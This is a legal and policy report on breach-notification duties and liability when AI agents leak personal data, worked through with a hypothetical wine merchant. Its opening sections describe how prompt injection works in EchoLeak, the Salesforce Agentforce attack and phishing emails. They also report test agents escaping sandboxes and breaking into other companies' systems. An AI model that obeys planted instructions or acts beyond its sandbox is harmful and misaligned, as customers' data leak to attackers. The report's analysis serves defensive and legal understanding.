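# Breach notification and liability when AI agents leak personal data

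## How AI agents leak personal data, and who is involved

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Businesses use agents to answer customers, sort mail and search company files. Much of this work involves personal data, and much of it requires reading text that strangers wrote. An outsider can exploit that combination by sending the agent a message that causes it to pass private records to someone with no right to them.

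Breach notification laws require an organisation to tell a regulator, the affected people or both that a breach has happened, and liability rules determine who pays for the harm. Applying either to a leak by an AI agent requires knowing how the leak happened, in particular whose software sent the data and who could have stopped it.

### Prompt injection

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. In an agent, other software runs the model in a loop. The model receives a task and selects a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the longer text to select the next step. Within a few rounds, that text may contain the developer's instructions, an employee's request and the full contents of an email from a stranger to both.

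In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where an AI agent will read it, written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) traces agents' vulnerability to these attacks to the fact that models process plain text and have no clear mechanism for telling instructions from data.

Older software had a similar problem, when attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can largely prevent that because database commands have a fixed grammar, so a program can check that a box holds only a name or a date. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language allows no such check. A colleague and a thief could use identical words to ask an agent to forward a customer list. Developers add filters and markers that separate outside text from trusted text,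 which make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out the way a fixed grammar can.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether planted instructions could make an agent leak personal data. They built an agent for an invented bank and gave it ordinary customer tasks. The data it read while doing them contained instructions to email the customer's details to an outsider. On average, the attack worked about one time in five on the first 16 tasks they tried, with models that are now well out of date. Most models declined to disclose a password when the planted text asked for nothing else, but many disclosed an account balance or a home address. Their safety training seems to have covered obvious secrets better than the everyday details that make up most customer records.

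### How a leak unfolds

For such a leak to happen, a single agent must be able to read text from outside, reach private records, and send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post on a flaw in a Microsoft product.

In September 2026, security researchers at Zenity demonstrated such a leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's line of AI agents for work on customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the researchers got in through a public web form of the kind prospective buyers use to leave contact details. Whatever a visitor types into the form goes straight into the seller's customer records. When an agent later processed the planted record during normal business, it followed the text as an instruction, looked up other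 records and sent their contents to an outside server.

The attack was "zero-click", meaning nobody at the target company had to click on anything. The attacker also never logged in. In its test, Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes, but it noted that the agent's query tool can usually reach contacts as well. Zenity reported the problem to Salesforce in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

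Each step in that chain used a permission the agent already had. Removing any one of the three abilities stops the leak, but the company may also lose much of what it wanted the agent for.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract that material by sending an employee a single email containing hidden instructions. The employee only had to keep using Copilot as usual. If a later question led Copilot to retrieve the email, it retrieved the instructions too.

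*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the original account by the head of the lab, reports that the attack could leak anything in the model's working text, including the whole chat history and any email, file or Teams message that Copilot had fetched. Copilot could not send email on its own, but the program that displayed its answers could be made to contact an outside address automatically, which let the data out. A company that had checked only whether the assistant could send messages would have missed the risk.

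Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began repairs in the spring and completed them on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3, which is critical.

EchoLeak has no known victims. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked on a live commercial product. Microsoft said that nobody had used the flaw in an attack, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customer. Both companies have a stake in the story, but their interests differ. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it would have had good reason to publicise a victim.

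Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. This matters more for questions of responsibility than the severity score does, because the organisations whose data were at risk could protect themselves only by not using the feature. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, which suggests that Microsoft could have offered at least some of this protection as a setting from the start.

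### Cases with real victims

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a planted message made a company's own agent send out real customers' records. The closest case involves Meta.

In the spring of 2026, attackers discovered that Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram would help them get into other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they asked the assistant to link a new email address to the target's account, then used that address to reset the password. The method spread on the messaging service Telegram, and attackers briefly defaced accounts including that of the Obama White House. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, compared the trick to the way fraudsters talk human support staff into granting access.

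Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and instead blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account holder. The two accounts are compatible, since the assistant passed on a request it should not have and the check that should have caught it was missing. But which of these failures a company emphasizes may affect who is held responsible, and Meta had good reason to emphasize the missing check.

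The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the Meta breach and dates its start to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state was an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been genuine, and that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had seen.

The Meta case doesn't fully fit the pattern, because the attackers talked to the assistant directly instead of planting text for it to find, and the assistant gave access to accounts but didn't send out records itself. Researchers have come closer to the pattern in tests. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes an attack in which researchers got whole customer records out of a support agent, apparently without exposing any real person's data.

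Criminals are clearly trying to manipulate AI assistants. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual lure for the human reader (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). On 5 December Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, described three more zero-click methods against Copilot, collectively called ReLeak. Because tools like these are in circulation and a leak can be confirmed only if someone notices it, the absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such leak has occurred.

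### Three situations that look alike

News reports use phrases like "AI data breach" for events that have little in common legally. In a manipulated-agent leak, an outsider tricks the company's own agent into disclosing data, as in the Salesforce and Copilot demonstrations.

Mistaken disclosures involve no attacker. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that AI agents placed more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, some of them showing customer records. A Singapore case is often grouped with such leaks. The retailer Bee Cheng Hiang exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses in a marketing mailing, which Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, attributes to a bad AI prompt. Jungco (2026) writes in *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* that the company deployed AI-generated code without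 adequate testing. That makes it a fault in AI-written software, not the action of an agent acting on its own.

The third situation is a break-in by somebody else's agent. WorkOS, which sells software infrastructure to developers, lost customer records from an internal sales tool in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a security researcher came forward to say that an agent under test had left its isolated environment and reached WorkOS by accident. The Spanish data protection authority is investigating an alleged intrusion by an agent, according to Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026). OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they also compromised a customer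 of Modal Labs.

When a company discloses data by mistake, no outside wrongdoer is involved. If an outside agent breaks into its systems, the company is in much the same position as any other hacking victim, and the unfamiliar questions concern whoever launched the agent. Manipulation of a company's own agent has elements of both situations, because an outsider sets off the leak but the company's software carries it out, using access the company granted. Lawyers can therefore argue about whether anyone broke through the company's security at all, and about whose failure it was.

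### The parties

The affected person is the one whose data leak, and they have usually never heard of most of the other parties. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent on its own data and customers. It typically buys the agent from a vendor, which builds the product on a model provider's language model. The attacker is outside this chain. Often nobody can find the attacker or collect money from them, so in practice the dispute over costs is between the deployer, the vendor and the model provider.

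In EchoLeak, the deployers were the organisations that gave Copilot to their staff, Microsoft was the vendor, and Ravia identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4. One company can also hold several roles, as Meta did when it ran its own support assistant for its own users. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers. A weakness in one model can therefore appear in the agents of many unconnected deployers.

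EU data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from the processor, which handles them on the controller's behalf. The agent is neither. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), treats agents as a means by which controllers and processors handle data, much like any other system. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) stress that controller status depends on who actually sets the purposes and essential means of the processing, whatever a company calls itself, and that the EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers on a separate basis. A deployer will often be the controller and a vendor its processor, but this has to be checked against the facts of each case.

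### An invented example: the wine merchant

In a hypothetical case, an online wine merchant buys a customer support agent from a vendor, whose product runs on a separate provider's model. The agent can read incoming email, query the customer database and send email. An attacker emails it an instruction, which it follows by sending the records of 12,000 customers to an address the attacker controls. Nobody has stolen a password, and the agent has used only the access the merchant gave it.

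| Where the customers live | Number | What their records hold |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 8,000 | Names, email addresses, orders |
| United States | 4,000 | Names, email addresses, orders, driver's licence numbers |
| of whom in California | 1,500 | as for the United States |
| of whom in Washington State | 600 | as for the United States |
| of whom in other states | 1,900 | as for the United States |

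The merchant holds the licence numbers because it checks the age of its American customers before it ships them alcohol.

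## When a leak through an AI agent must be reported

The main breach notification laws in the EU and the United States have no special rules for AI agents, so the wine merchant has to apply rules that legislators wrote with stolen laptops and hacked databases in mind. The deadlines depend on when the merchant finds out about the leak. Suppose a customer complains on Monday about a scam email that quotes her latest order. On Wednesday an employee searches the support agent's outgoing mail and finds that the agent sent 12,000 customer records to a stranger.

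### Whether the leak is a breach under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, an email address or a wine order. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access.

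The leak is probably a breach of security under GDPR even though the agent stayed within its permissions. Article 32 requires organisational as well as technical measures against unauthorised disclosure, and a support agent that will email the customer database to a stranger suggests that the merchant's measures of both kinds were inadequate.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has also treated incidents in which staff were tricked as breaches. Its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) describes a telephone company whose call centre changed a customer's billing address at the request of an impostor who had passed the company's usual identity check. The EDPB still concluded that the company had to notify both the authority and the customer. If an employee who is tricked can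 cause a reportable breach, software doing the same job presumably can too.

Accidental disclosures are also breaches, so the email counts as one even if the merchant can't establish whether a planted instruction or an agent error caused it. The merchant can't treat the agent as the responsible party, because the AEPD regards agents as tools. As the controller, the merchant has the duty to report.

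### The 72-hour deadline

Article 33 requires the controller to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on Personal Data Breach Notification* (2023) treat a controller as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. When it first learns of a possible breach, the controller may investigate for a short time before the 72 hours begin.

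Monday's complaint probably doesn't give the merchant that certainty, because a scammer could have learned about one order from the customer's own inbox. The complaint still obliges the merchant to investigate promptly. The 72 hours start with Wednesday's discovery and end on Saturday. A merchant that left the complaint unread for three weeks would have trouble justifying a late report to an authority by saying that it started investigating late.

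The agent's log recorded the outgoing email as soon as the agent sent it, so the merchant's own systems held evidence of the leak from the beginning. But on the AEPD's view of agents as tools, a log entry that no person has read probably doesn't make the merchant aware of the leak, while an alert that staff saw and ignored probably does. The rule therefore gives little help where the deployer has no practical way to notice the leak.

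Article 33 allows a controller to send information in stages, so the merchant can notify by Saturday without having every detail. It can begin with the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the steps taken in response. This suits agent leaks, where the merchant may know within an hour what data left the company but need weeks to work out which email caused it.

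The merchant's location determines where it reports and which records it must include. A merchant with its main establishment in the EU normally reports to that country's authority. The EDPB guidelines require a merchant with no EU establishment to notify the authority in each member state where affected customers live, which for 8,000 customers could mean more than twenty reports. GDPR applies to all the personal data that an EU-based company handles in its business there, including data about Americans, so an EU-based merchant would report all 12,000 records, while one based only in Oregon would report 8,000.

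A controller doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. The merchant does have to report this one, even though its European records contain no passwords or bank details. Someone deliberately extracted the records and seems to be using them already, and a scam email is more convincing when it quotes a real order. The EDPB counts a recipient's possible malice as a factor that raises the risk. Even if the merchant had concluded that it didn't have to report, Article 33 would require it to keep a record of the breach, which the authority could inspect.

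### Whether to tell the customers

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people without undue delay when a breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. It sets no deadline in hours.

Whether the merchant must tell the 8,000 European customers is arguable. Their data are ordinary, and most recipients of the scam email will delete it. But the leak is large and deliberate, and a warning would help customers recognise the scam. A cautious adviser would probably recommend telling them, and if the merchant decides not to, the authority can order it to. If GDPR also covers the American customers, the case for telling them is much stronger, because a driver's licence number can help a thief impersonate its holder.

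Controllers can avoid notifying individuals if they had made the data unreadable, for example by encryption, or if they have since removed the high risk. Neither exception is likely to help here. The merchant's database may well be encrypted in storage, but the agent needs readable records to answer customers, and it sent them in readable form. Encryption in storage gives little protection when an attacker persuades an authorised system to look up the data.

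### What the vendor must tell the merchant

If the vendor is the merchant's processor, Article 33(2) requires it to notify the merchant, as controller, without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach. According to the EDPB guidelines, the vendor should do so without first assessing the risk, which is the controller's job.

This duty could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a vendor with thousands of customers may notice the same suspicious instruction in many of their agents at once, while each customer sees one odd email at most. But the EDPB treats the controller as aware once the processor has told it. If the vendor finds the leak on 1 March and tells the merchant on 10 March, the merchant's 72 hours begin on 10 March. The vendor may have broken its own duty, but the merchant's customers have gone nine days without a warning. Many contracts therefore require the processor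 to notify the controller within a fixed time, such as 24 or 48 hours.

A vendor that keeps customer conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its product, may be a controller for that use. It would then have to notify the authority and the affected people itself.

These rules do not require a vendor to disclose a flaw that nobody has exploited. EchoLeak has no known victims, so there was no known personal data breach to report under Article 33.

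### The proposal to relax the EU rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change these duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 and would have to notify the authority only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk, the threshold that now applies to notices to individuals. Bright Defense (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, argues that the higher threshold may matter more in practice than the extra day.

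Under current law, the wine merchant clearly has to notify the authority about the leak of its European records, but whether it must also notify customers is debatable. Under the proposal, both duties would depend on whether the risk to customers is high, which is the debatable point. A merchant based outside the EU that judged the risk to its 8,000 European customers to be less than high would notify neither the authority nor the customers, and would record the leak only internally. Many manipulated support agents will expose this sort of data, such as contact details and order histories, so the change could keep regulators from learning of a large share of agent leaks.

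The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, nevertheless backed both the longer deadline and the higher threshold in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to the slide deck *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They opposed the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. According to Bright Defense, they supported the new reporting rules because these could cut administrative work significantly without weakening protection.

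In June, the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate legislation, produced a compromise draft that kept the 96-hour deadline, the high-risk threshold and the duty to document every breach, whatever the risk (Council of the EU, 2026). The EDPB would propose lists of circumstances that are and are not likely to create a high risk, and the Commission could then adopt them. An entry on records that software has sent to an attacker would remove much of the merchant's doubt.

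EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that they want a reporting portal in each country instead of the single EU portal the Commission had proposed. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the position keeps the 96-hour deadline, but that the change is not yet law.

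The European Parliament is further behind. Its members presented a first draft report in July (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026), and by October the privacy group noyb had analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on GDPR and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only when Parliament has agreed its position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold therefore still apply in early December 2026, and a company that already worked to 96 hours would risk reporting late.

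### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal breach notification law, but all fifty states have their own. Each state's law protects its residents wherever the company is based, so a leak of 4,000 American records can fall under dozens of state laws.

States differ on what counts as a breach. Washington and California define it as unauthorised *acquisition* of data, which roughly means an outsider obtained the data. Florida's law refers to unauthorised *access*, and New York's covers both. When an agent emails records to an attacker, the attacker has acquired them under any of these laws. The wording matters more in cases like Meta's, where intruders got into accounts but the company did not know what they had seen. Opening the account is probably enough under an access law. Under an acquisition law, the company has to decide whether it reasonably believes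 the intruder obtained the data. If an agent looks up records on an attacker's instruction and a filter then blocks the outgoing message, neither kind of law clearly requires notice, because no outsider has reached the data.

Most state laws also apply only to listed types of data. Constangy's *Washington Data Breach Notification Statute*, a law firm's summary of the rules for businesses, gives Washington's list as a name combined with an item such as:

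- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence number
- a full date of birth
- a passport number
- a financial account number with its access code
- medical or biometric data

The merchant has to notify its American customers because it kept their licence numbers after checking their ages. If it had checked each licence and stored only a note that the customer was an adult, most state laws wouldn't require notice, because names, email addresses and wine orders aren't enough to trigger it. If it had stored dates of birth instead of licence numbers, it would have to notify the 600 customers in Washington but probably not the 1,500 in California, because California's list of covered data doesn't include them. GDPR would apply to the European records in every case.

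Washington also excuses a company from giving notice when the breach is not reasonably likely to subject consumers to a risk of harm, and many other states have similar exceptions. The merchant can't plausibly qualify when a stranger has obtained thousands of licence numbers by deception. Florida makes its exception harder to use by requiring a company to consult law enforcement and keep a written record of its reasoning. California has no such exception.

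Once a state law applies, the remaining question is time. Washington requires notice to affected people within 30 calendar days of discovery, although a company may take longer if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach or if the police ask it to wait. When more than 500 residents are entitled to notice, the company must also notify the state attorney general within 30 days. With 600 customers in Washington, the merchant is just over that line. Constangy's summary lists what the attorney general must receive:

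- the number of residents affected
- the types of data
- the dates of the breach and of its discovery
- the steps taken to contain it
- a sample of the notice to customers

The list doesn't include the cause, so the merchant could comply fully without mentioning that an AI agent sent the records.

Since 1 January 2026, California has required companies to notify people within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach. Before that, it required only notice without unreasonable delay. A company may take longer if police request a delay or if it needs the time to establish the scope of the breach. If more than 500 Californians are entitled to notice, the company must also send the attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. The notice must include a general description of what happened, if the company can determine it by then. A merchant could still write that "an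 unauthorised party obtained customer information" without mentioning the AI agent.

The other 1,900 customers live in states that set limits of 30 to 60 days or require only prompt notice. It would be simpler for the merchant to notify everyone within 30 days and then check which attorneys general also require a report.

### The exception for an "employee or agent"

State breach laws commonly contain an exception for employees and agents that, at first glance, seems to cover AI agents. For public bodies, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 42.56.590 Personal information* exempts "Good faith acquisition of personal information by an employee or agent", but only if the acquisition serves the organisation's purposes and "when the personal information is not used or subject to further unauthorized disclosure". Constangy gives the same exception for businesses.

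Washington enacted the section in 2005, and California had put a similar exception into the first state breach law in 2002. In legal texts at that time, an agent was a person or company with authority to act for someone else, such as a billing firm or outside accountant. Under the exception, a company did not have to announce a breach each time a clerk opened the wrong file in good faith and then closed it.

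Legislators who meant to include software could have used the term "electronic agent", which the federal electronic signatures law of 2000 defines as a computer program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Washington's breach statute cites that law in its rules on sending notices by email, yet its exception refers only to an "employee or agent". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, supports the same reading. It describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and does not accept that they can be agents in the legal sense.

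A merchant relying on the exception could reply that courts should read old words in light of new technology, and that its software does what a human assistant did in 2005. Even if a court agreed, the merchant would still lose, because the rest of the exception's sentence removes the protection after a "further unauthorized disclosure," and the agent passed the records to a stranger. The agent's retrieval of the records might be innocent, but the attacker also acquired them, without good faith or any connection to the merchant's purposes.

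Washington's good-faith exception probably helps with leaks that stay inside an organisation. An employee might ask an assistant such as Copilot about a project and receive a colleague's medical details. If the employee received them in good faith during work and doesn't use or repeat them, the company probably doesn't have to report the leak under Washington law. The exception may also cover an engineer at the vendor who reads customer records while repairing the merchant's support agent, because the vendor is a company and can be the merchant's agent in the traditional sense. GDPR has no matching exception, though an internal mistake like this may carry so little risk that the controller only has to record it.

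### Health data and listed companies

A clinic whose AI support agent leaked patient data would have to follow the breach rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal law on health privacy. The rule covers the acquisition, access, use and disclosure of patient data, and it presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The clinic must consider what the data were, who received them, whether that person actually viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk.

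The clinic would have to notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. If the breach affected 500 or more people, the clinic would also have to notify the federal health department within the same period. It would report smaller breaches annually. A vendor that handles patient data for the clinic must notify the clinic, also within 60 days.

HIPAA is stricter than GDPR about when the reporting period starts. Under HIPAA, an organisation discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known of it with reasonable diligence. If a clinic never checked its AI agent's outgoing messages, its 60 days could therefore begin before anyone noticed the leak. The rule also treats the clinic as knowing what its workforce and agents know. It expressly defines agents by the federal common law of agency, which is further evidence that breach laws use the word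 in its legal sense.

Companies listed on US stock markets have a separate duty to investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. A leak of 12,000 records would rarely be material to a large retailer, but a flaw that let attackers manipulate one vendor's agents at thousands of businesses might well be material to the vendor.

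### What vendors must report about flaws in their products

The rules so far apply when personal data have leaked. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report certain flaws in hardware and software sold in the EU, including products that were on the market before that date.

The duty applies when a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer must send an early warning to the national computer security response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Within 72 hours, it must add general information about the flaw and any available countermeasures. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security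 incidents that affect the product.

This duty could indirectly help the wine merchant's customers. If the vendor learned that criminals were using a particular message against its support agents, it would have to warn the businesses that use those agents, even those that had seen no sign of a leak. The merchant might then search its mail log weeks before a customer complained.

The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, so researchers' demonstrations don't count. EchoLeak and Zenity's attack on Salesforce agents would not have triggered it on the facts the companies have given.

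The other limit concerns cloud software. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. An agent built into a desktop or phone app, such as Copilot in installed Office programs, is probably covered, together with the vendor's servers behind it. A support agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers and is managed by the merchant through a web browser, as many business agents are, is probably not covered. Vendors of such agents may instead have to report significant incidents under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cloud providers above a certain size, but that duty applies to serious disruption or damage, not to individual flaws.

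It is also unclear how the duty applies to prompt injection in general. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and language models' inability to reliably separate instructions from data seems to fit. If so, a vendor might have to report every planted message that succeeds. Or it might have to report the underlying weakness only once, in which case the 14-day period might never begin because the vendor can't fully fix the weakness. Vendors will probably report specific routes, such as the automatic web request in EchoLeak, because they can fix those.

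### The merchant's duties and deadlines

The table assumes that the vendor is a processor and that the merchant found the leaked message on Wednesday.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Application to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Vendor tells merchant | Without undue delay once aware | Applies if the vendor discovers the leak |
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Merchant tells data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Applies; due Saturday |
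| GDPR, Article 34 | Merchant tells affected people | Without undue delay, if high risk is likely | Arguable for the 8,000 Europeans; likely for the 4,000 Americans if the merchant is based in the EU |
| Washington law | Vendor tells merchant | Immediately after discovery | Applies if the vendor holds the data and discovers the leak |
| Washington law | Merchant tells 600 customers | 30 days from discovery | Applies because of the licence numbers |
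| Washington law | Merchant tells attorney general | 30 days from discovery | Applies because more than 500 residents are affected |
| California law | Merchant tells 1,500 customers | 30 days from discovery | Applies because of the licence numbers |
| California law | Merchant sends attorney general a sample notice | 15 days after notifying customers | Applies because more than 500 residents are affected |
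| Other state laws | Merchant tells 1,900 customers and, in some states, officials | Usually 30 to 60 days, or promptly | Applies in general; details vary by state |
| HIPAA | Health organisation tells patients and the health department | At most 60 days from discovery | Does not apply to a wine merchant |
| SEC rule | Listed company tells investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | Applies only if the merchant is listed and the leak is material |
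| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor tells national response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Probably does not apply if the agent runs only in the cloud |

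## Who pays for the leak under current law

The wine merchant's customers will turn to the merchant first, because it is the only company in the chain they have dealt with. What they can recover depends mostly on where they live. A European can claim for the distress of losing control of her data, while an American usually has to show a loss of money or rely on a statute that sets an amount. The merchant can then try to recover its costs from the vendor, but its contract will probably keep it from recovering much.

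### Compensation for the European customers

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation from the controller or processor. The damage can be "non-material", meaning distress and similar harm rather than lost money.

The leading case on hacked data is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). Attackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency, and in 2019 the personal data of more than 6 million people appeared on the internet. One of those people sought 1,000 leva (about €510) in compensation for her fear that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken all necessary precautions and could not be liable for a crime by outsiders.

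The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a leak does not by itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate, because GDPR requires measures appropriate to the risk, not prevention of every breach. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. That helps claimants a great deal, because someone who has only exchanged emails with a merchant's agent cannot know how the merchant set it up. The Court also held that an outside attack does not excuse a controller unless the controller proves that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

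The merchant would therefore have to justify its setup to a judge, who would identify the risks and decide whether the precautions matched them, given the state of the art and the cost. Prompt injection is well documented, so the merchant could hardly call it unforeseeable. The argument would be about practical details, such as whether the agent could look up any customer's record or only that of the person writing in, and whether anything stopped it from sending thousands of records to one outside address. A merchant that could have added such limits cheaply, and didn't, would probably lose. A company breached through a flaw like EchoLeak, which its discoverers believe no administrator setting could have prevented, would have a much better defence.

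The customer must still prove that she suffered damage and that the infringement caused it. In C-300/21, an earlier case about the Austrian postal service, the Court ruled that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The damage must still be real, so national courts must check that a claimant's fear of misuse is well founded. Bristows' *GDPR more CJEU decisions on compensation for non-material damage* describes a later ruling that a claimant who alleges fear without proving its consequences gets no compensation. The merchant's customers are in a good position to prove damage because at least one scammer is already quoting a customer's order back to her.

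Courts disagree about whether a customer has to prove distress. Germany's Federal Court of Justice holds that losing control of one's data is itself damage. In November 2025 it applied that view to a music streaming service whose former processor had kept user data after the contract ended. The users' details were then offered for sale on the darknet. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), a commentary by a law firm that defends companies, objects that the EU court treats loss of control only as a possible cause of damage. A month after that commentary appeared, the EU court ruled in *Brillen Rottler*, a dispute between an optician and a man who had asked to see his data. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, read the ruling as support for the German judges, provided that the claimant really lost control and did not cause the loss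 himself.

The streaming case also matters to any deployer that changes vendors. The German judges found the streaming service at fault because it had accepted an emailed promise to delete the data and waited more than three years to ask for confirmation. If the merchant switched agents and the old vendor kept its logs of customer emails, the merchant could still be liable for a leak of those logs.

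Damages per person are small. German judges have suggested about €100 for loss of control alone. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports an award of €400 against the European Commission for unlawfully transferring one person's data to the United States, in a decision then under appeal. According to Allnutt and Becker, the Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that Article 82 exists only to compensate, so judges must ignore the company's degree of fault when they set the amount.

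At €100 each, the 8,000 European customers could claim €800,000. If the merchant is based in the EU, GDPR also protects the American customers, and the total would be €1.2 million. Few people claim, however. In Bulgaria several hundred of the 6 million sued, on the order of one in 10,000, and at that rate the merchant would face one claim at most. But since 2023 EU law has required member states to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of groups. A group action for a few thousand customers would cost the merchant far more than a handful of individual suits.

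### Fines under GDPR

Data protection authorities can also fine the merchant, and the money goes to the state, not to the customers. Under Article 83, the maximum fine for failures of security or notification is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles of data protection, which include keeping data secure, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. An authority can often treat the same leak as either kind of breach. The maximum could exceed a small merchant's whole turnover, but Article 83 also requires fines to be proportionate, and small companies usually pay a tiny fraction of the maximum.

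A company owes compensation or a fine only if it was at fault, but in compensation cases courts presume fault unless the company disproves it. The degree of fault can increase the fine but not the compensation. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but that they may do so even when a processor handled the data on the controller's behalf. So buying the agent from a vendor would not protect the merchant from a fine.

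Authorities have penalised poor design much more heavily than poor reporting. In December 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach in which attackers exploited a Facebook feature to take over accounts. Only €11 million of that was for an incomplete notification and poor records of the breach. The other €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the feature's design and default settings, as Article 25 requires of controllers. Meta had designed the feature itself, but a merchant that buys an agent would have to answer for a design it depends on the vendor to provide.

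### When the vendor is liable to the customers

Under GDPR, a processor is liable for damage only if it has broken a duty the regulation places specifically on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. Article 32 requires processors as well as controllers to keep personal data secure, so a vendor whose agent lacked reasonable protections can owe compensation directly to the merchant's customers.

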